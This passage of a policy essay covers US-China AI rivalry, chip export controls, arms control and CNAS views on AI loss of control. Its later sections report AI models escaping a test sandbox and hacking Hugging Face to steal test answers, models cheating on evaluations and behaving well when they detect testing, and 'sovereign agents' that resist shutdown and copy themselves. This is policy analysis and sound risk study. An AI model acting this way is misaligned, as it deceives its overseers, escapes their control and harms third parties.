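He prefers the term "security dilemma", a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The wording matters to him because talk of a race can help cause one. In Foreign Affairs (2019), he argued that the real danger for each country was a perception of a race that would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", not falling behind. In the game, talk of a race raises *p*.

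The spending test has become less informative since 2021. Egan and colleagues reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. Scharre excluded private money because most of it does not go into weapons, which is still true. But the Pentagon now buys its most capable AI from companies that build it mainly for civilian customers, so a country can race in military AI without a large increase in its defence budget.

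Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had made a bleaker argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). Scharre thinks armed forces might manage the risks of AI reasonably well if they were not competing. Danzig expected the United States to lose control of some of what it built even without competition, because complex and opaque technologies interact in unforeseen ways. He argued that technological superiority would not solve this problem, because it deters attacks but does not prevent accidents. Other countries also soon copy new technology, often with less money for safety, and an escaped pathogen or computer virus spreads across borders.

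Danzig therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents control their own systems through agreed reporting, shared controls and common contingency plans. He had less faith than Scharre in keeping humans in the loop, which he thought was "of little and declining benefit".

### Winning safely

In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Danzig. He agreed that a race to the bottom was possible, but thought near-equality between the two countries would cause one, since he expected little cooperation from China. He therefore wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as possible on all four of Scharre's battlegrounds. He also thought spreading American AI abroad might do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing, because he saw China's poor safety culture as probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk.

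A large lead reduces *L* for the United States, as a country two years ahead has time for a few months of testing. It may also raise *L* for China, which then has more reason to hurry. So Drexel's strategy depends on the leader using its lead to test, and on the follower's accidents not spreading beyond its borders. The second condition is unlikely, judging by his own example of NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread out of control and eventually hit Russia as well. He still supported some diplomacy. Of the four areas he studied, he rated catastrophic risk the most promising for cooperation, though only "medium-low", and he favoured continued work on norms for AI in nuclear command.

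Egan and colleagues argue that safety and leadership do not conflict. They call risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", and point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back by decades. After a comparable AI disaster, the United States could lose the lead it had rushed to protect. Leaders who accept this will put a higher value on *a*. Egan and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models, to lead the government's work on AI risk. They also want a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. The government may need that plan, because a company that delays a product pays for the delay immediately, while the whole industry shares the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

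In *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, Remler (2026) argues that officials should assess what Chinese systems can do instead of measuring how far behind they are in an "AI race." Chinese developers publish powerful models for anyone to download, so a bigger American lead does not stop criminals or hostile governments from using them. He cites a finding that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

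Such assessments could reduce the uncertainty that starts Scharre's mechanism. But Remler also describes China's AI rules as a means of political control, not safety "in the Western sense". An American official who believes this has more reason to expect China to cut corners on safety, and therefore more reason to do so first.

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The best argument for the controls is that developers need a lead to have time to be careful. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend three extra months on testing and still be nine months ahead. Restricting chips is a good way to preserve that lead because chips are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and the largest AI systems need many of them. The controls seem to be having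 an effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China's own chip industry was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Critics reply that the controls make China more desperate and less trusting. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle in which American restrictions and Chinese retaliation escalate until a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Chinese developers who fear being shut out permanently have a stronger motive to skip tests. Their government also has less reason to believe American assurances about safety or to reveal how it tests its own systems. The controls may not preserve the American lead either, since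 they encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent himself said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop domestic chips. Scharre warned in *Foreign Policy* in early 2023 that decoupling would waste American leverage, which lasts only as long as China depends on foreign chips.

The controls have not prevented talks so far. The Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, the two leaders still agreed on a principle for military AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the tighter controls would strain a fragile détente.

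A larger weakness in the argument for a safety margin is that export controls do not require any American company to use its lead for testing, and American companies are also racing one another. Without a testing requirement, the controls may give companies extra time that none of them use for safety.

### Confidence-building and arms control

Scharre first recommends that the United States test its own systems better, because it can do that whatever China decides. He also recommends costly signals, such as paying for safety research and test facilities. These are more convincing than speeches because a government that planned to neglect safety would be less likely to pay for them. Finally, he wants officials to explain the dangers of competition publicly and to stop declaring an arms race. Drexel, by contrast, advises the United States to focus less on risks when it promotes American AI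 abroad.

Scharre also favours confidence-building measures, steps short of a treaty that rivals take to lower the risk of accidents or of misreading each other's actions. He and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed one in a 2021 CNAS report, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other. Rivals can keep such an agreement without trusting each other much, because each can see how the other's ships and drones behave.

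Arms control requires more, as Megan Lamberth and Scharre argue in "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence", in the Texas National Security Review. Countries must first want a limit, usually because they find a weapon horrible or destabilising and can do without its military benefits. The limit must also be workable, with a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, a manageable number of countries whose consent matters, and some way for each to comply and to check on the others. Poison gas met enough of these conditions for states to ban its use in war in 1925. It had caused great suffering in the First World War without giving either side much advantage.

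AI as a whole fails most of these tests, because it is useful almost everywhere and many countries can obtain it. Software is hard to check even if inspectors are allowed to read it, because a weapon's owner could install a different version after they left. Governments would also hesitate to show inspectors code that might reveal how to defeat the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting things that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features, its behaviour or the computing hardware behind it. This would help only partly, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without knowing what the chips are computing. Narrow agreements that each side has its own reasons to keep are therefore the most likely to last.

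### US-China talks in late 2026

The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts sent by the US and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) called the results modest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

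The official dialogue then lapsed for two years. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which makes a Chinese case for cooperating while competing. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a confidence-building measure of the kind Scharre proposed in 2021. But a week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after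 an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced the agreement on military AI but described it in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would go well beyond current US policy, which permits autonomous weapons. The second is much narrower and would not have prevented that spring's near miss over a Chinese ship, in which people were already making the decisions.

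Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne carried. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation, but the 2024 statement remains the more explicit commitment. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the new pledge would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

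## How AI could escape human control, and how far Scharre and CNAS share existential-risk concerns

The third danger Scharre and his colleagues describe is loss of control, which could happen without a war or a foreign rival. CNAS treated it as one technical problem among many until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers.

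### The argument for existential risk

People who think AI could end humanity's future usually argue in five steps:

1. AI comes to exceed human ability in most of the work that confers power, such as planning, science and persuasion.
2. Its goals differ from those its developers intended.
3. It gains the means to act on those goals, such as money, computers or weapons.
4. People fail to correct it in time.
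5. The outcome is permanent, because humanity dies out or never regains control of its future.

An AI system's goals can differ from its developers' goals without any malice. Developers train a system by rewarding certain behaviour, and many goals can produce that behaviour. Whatever its goal, the system will usually be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources. A capable system would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody had given it a survival instinct.

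The conclusion depends on all five steps, so modest doubts about each make it much less likely. If every step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, all five together are about 33 per cent likely (0.8⁵). At 50 per cent each, the figure is about 3 per cent. A catastrophe from which humanity could recover needs fewer steps, since a system no more intelligent than its operators could still do great damage if it had the wrong goal and enough access.

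### Scharre on superhuman AI

Scharre devoted one chapter of *Army of None* to superhuman AI, titled "Summoning the Demon" after Elon Musk's 2014 description of AI development. The chapter covers an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement speeds up the next, and the argument that such a system would resist shutdown. Scharre also reports the views of researchers who think general AI is distant or controllable, and he doesn't settle the dispute. He put the chapter at the end of the part of the book about flash wars, which makes superhuman AI look like an extreme case of a problem that starts with fast, brittle machines.

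Scharre took a similar approach in his December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepted that AI may come to think better than people, though he said many kinds of problems were still very hard for it. He thought there was "probably value in keeping humans in control of warfare" even if AI were better.

Scharre has less to say about AI systems with the wrong goals. His main worry, as with nuclear warnings, is that AI will misjudge unfamiliar situations. He thinks AI could become better than people at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Judging whether a man with a rifle is an enemy is much harder, because civilians may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. The existential-risk argument instead concerns a system that understands the situation very well but pursues the wrong goals.

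Scharre also describes armed forces handing power to AI to keep pace with their rivals, whereas in the usual account a system takes it by deception or hacking. He doubts that AI will change the physical world quickly. On whether it might produce better materials, he said "maybe incrementally", and noted that aircraft propulsion has improved slowly. Someone who expects AI to do decades of research in a year would reject that comparison, because human engineers set the pace of past improvements.

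Scharre agrees that people may be unable to correct machines in time, since nobody knows how to end a war fought at superhuman speed. But his war scenarios leave out the claim that the outcome would be permanent. He thinks people will probably have to suffer and die before such a war ends, which assumes that governments will still be able to end it.

The timelines Scharre gave in the interview are for military adoption of AI. He expects more drones with somewhat more autonomy within five to ten years, small swarms within 15 to 20, and something close to a battlefield singularity in 30 or 40. He gave no date in that forecast for AI that outperforms people in general, and no probability of catastrophe. His dates are late partly because he thinks armed forces adopt new technology cautiously, so the dates are weak evidence of when the technology itself will arrive.

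### *Catalyzing Crisis*

In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Withers give CNAS's most careful account of what counts as an AI catastrophe. They sort crises by how well governments can cope with them. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, but the state at first cannot manage the effects or mismanages them, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

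They then describe four sources of danger:

- new capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons;
- technical failures, including misalignment and loss of control;
- the integration of AI into complex systems, where operators may trust it too much;
- the conditions in which developers work, including competition and poor safety cultures.

Drexel and Withers expect these to be most dangerous in combination. They single out China, as does Drexel's later report on US-China rivalry, and cite its government's record of mismanaging crises and censoring news of accidents.

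Drexel and Withers separated catastrophic from existential risks for practical reasons. Experts disagreed sharply about extinction, and their dispute was distracting from dangers that the two considered nearer and less speculative. Officials already worried about nuclear escalation, biological attacks and financial collapse, so they could act on the AI versions of these threats without first deciding whether a superhuman system was possible. Drexel and Withers considered catastrophic risks "manageable" and warned against fixating on worst cases. They saw no obvious sign that AI at the time had significantly changed catastrophic risk in any single field.

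The definition works better for sudden events than for slow ones. If people gradually handed decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, there might never be a day when the crisis overwhelmed any government. Civilisation might not collapse either, although humanity would have permanently lost control of its future. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, another security think tank, describes gradual loss of control as the most likely kind. Its five-level scale ends at the point where corrective measures no longer work. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, also treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

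### The warning shot

In March 2026, CNAS still treated AI agents mainly as a security problem. Its submission to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), called trust the core challenge and noted that many of the underlying security questions already existed, although agents added some new ones.

The OpenAI incident changed the tone. The company had given two models, one of them unreleased, a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped, worked out that the test answers were stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its systems to get them. No person directed the attack. Hugging Face said the models had reached only limited internal data and credentials.

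Six days after the disclosure, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan called the incident a "warning shot" in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). They wrote that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to control it and that alignment remained an unsolved scientific problem. They cited a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that advanced models had cheated in at least one in six of their successes on its hardest tasks. They added that OpenAI had apparently learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face described it publicly roughly a week later.

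The incident is good evidence that a model can act against its operators' wishes on real systems and that the operators may not notice. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will develop ambitions of their own, because these models were trying to pass the test people had set them. The incident also did not require superhuman ability in every area. Scanlon and Egan warned of consequences "far graver than a cyber breach" but did not mention extinction.

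They proposed four priorities for Washington. The first was alignment research, including guidance that companies could work together on it without breaking antitrust law. The second was oversight of the models companies use internally, which in early 2026 were about two months ahead of public ones. The third was mandatory incident reporting, because companies can keep quiet about failures that harm no one outside the company. The fourth was more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which gets roughly $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets about $88 million. Outside analysts have recommended between $59 million and $100 million for the center.

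### Sovereign agents

More escapes came to light that summer, involving models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot as well as tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. By the autumn, CNAS was considering what would happen if an escaped agent could keep itself running, in *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Egan and Withers. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described the danger as "agents that never stop".

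According to early accounts of the report, a persistent agent operates outside human control but pursues a fixed goal with an end point, such as passing a test. A sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. At a minimum, it can keep itself running and change its own instructions. A more advanced one could also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. Hayum, Egan and Withers judge that sovereign agents will be possible soon, if they are not already.

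None of the summer's known escapes went that far. The post *on the loose*, from AI policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers throughout. They did not copy themselves elsewhere or look for replacement machines, so somebody could have shut them down. These agents differ from a sovereign one partly in ability and partly in goals, and the incident tells us more about ability. An agent that can break into a company to find test answers may well have many of the skills it would need to hide there, but that doesn't mean it would ever try to.

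The subtitle goes further than *Catalyzing Crisis* by treating an irreversible outcome as something governments should plan for. An irreversible outcome need not be an existential one. Nobody has rid the internet of malware, and people live with the harm it does. Agents that nobody could remove might be a permanent nuisance, a catastrophe or worse, depending on how capable they became and what they did to the people trying to remove them.

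Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, described one way such an agent might do harm out of proportion to its power. A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear states for its own gain. Strategists usually imagine that third party as a small state or a terrorist group, but Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst, suggests it could be an AI nobody controls. This is speculation, and an agent trying to survive would have good reason not to start a war that could destroy its data centres and power supply.

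Hayum, Egan and Withers want AI companies to test for sovereign capabilities as part of their safety frameworks, and legislators to require transparency and incident reports. They want developers and government agencies to build isolated test sites and ways to shut agents down, and Congress to make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it does. They also propose a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, the coalition that fought the Conficker computer worm from 2009. That precedent is only partly encouraging. The coalition largely kept the worm's creators from using the machines they had infected, but millions of those machines stayed infected, and Conficker could not rewrite itself.

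Liability would give companies a reason to be careful before an agent escapes, but Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear answer on whether current US law can hold AI companies responsible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might apply, but its main offences require that someone intentionally accessed a computer, and in the OpenAI case no person meant to break into Hugging Face. Even a new law would do little if nobody could identify the agent's developer, or if the damage exceeded what the developer could pay.

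### What officials think

Concern about loss of control extends well beyond CNAS. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and experts, 87 per cent of whom had worked in government. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

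Survey respondents estimated the probability that "AI operates outside human control within ten years". The median estimate was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or higher. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Some of that spread may come from the wording, which could describe a single escaped agent or the end of human government. Asked whether operators could detect and stop an agent that exceeded its limits, 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible.

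Only one in four respondents put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 per cent or more, so the median was below 10 per cent, even though 2050 is much more than ten years away. Most respondents therefore seem to think that AI could escape human control without causing a global catastrophe, which is close to CNAS's position. But 61 per cent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

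Respondents also expected AI to advance faster than Scharre's military timelines might suggest. Sixty-three per cent thought systems resembling artificial general intelligence, able to match people at most kinds of work, would arrive by 2032. Both forecasts could be right if armed forces are slow to adopt what companies build.

The survey cannot show what American officials in general believe. The institute recruited through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, sent 350 invitations and paid $150 for a completed survey. People who already worried about AI were probably more likely to answer, and 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A larger sample drawn from the same networks would have the same bias, although the foreword suggests that the sample size guards against it. The results show that many experienced officials take loss of control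 seriously. They held these views before the summer's escapes became public, as the lead author pointed out in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, so the results are a useful baseline for later surveys.

### Too little concern, or too much?

Many AI safety researchers would say that CNAS still underrates the danger of superhuman systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can learn from failures only while AI is too weak to defeat humanity, because the first serious failure of a superhuman system could leave no one able to correct it. Scanlon and Egan want governments to learn from warning shots, but this works only if warnings keep coming and later failures resemble earlier ones. More testing is also a weak safeguard if models behave well because they detect that they are being tested,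 a problem Withers himself described in *Off Target*.

This criticism has grown stronger since 2024. Drexel and Withers set existential risk aside partly because the necessary capabilities seemed further off, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In July, Scanlon and Egan noted that a model had just helped to settle an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, yet none of their four priorities would slow the development of more capable models. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier. CNAS can reply that its proposals are useful whether or not superhuman AI is near, and that Congress is more likely to pass a reporting law than a halt. That is a good reason to start with such measures, but it does not show that they would be enough.

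Other critics think the centre and its allies already talk about loss of control too much. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) argued that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully treats it as human and hides other important issues. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) warned that AI companies have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. AI Frontiers points out that the Pentagon, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, which also funds CNAS, have funded research on whether AI might start a nuclear war.

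The near miss over the Chinese ship supports these critics. It apparently came closer to starting a war than any escaped agent has, and it required only a chatbot's mistake that people believed. But there is little sign that worry about loss of control has crowded out other concerns among security professionals. In the institute's survey, 72 per cent ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, compared with 39 per cent for people gradually ceding agency to AI. The military risk they ranked highest was AI speeding up decisions beyond human command, which Scharre also fears.

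The critics have a better case about remedies. Scanlon and Egan's reporting proposal focuses on the companies that develop AI, but the ship incident involved an analyst using it inside the armed forces. The public learned of that error only from the press, months after it happened.
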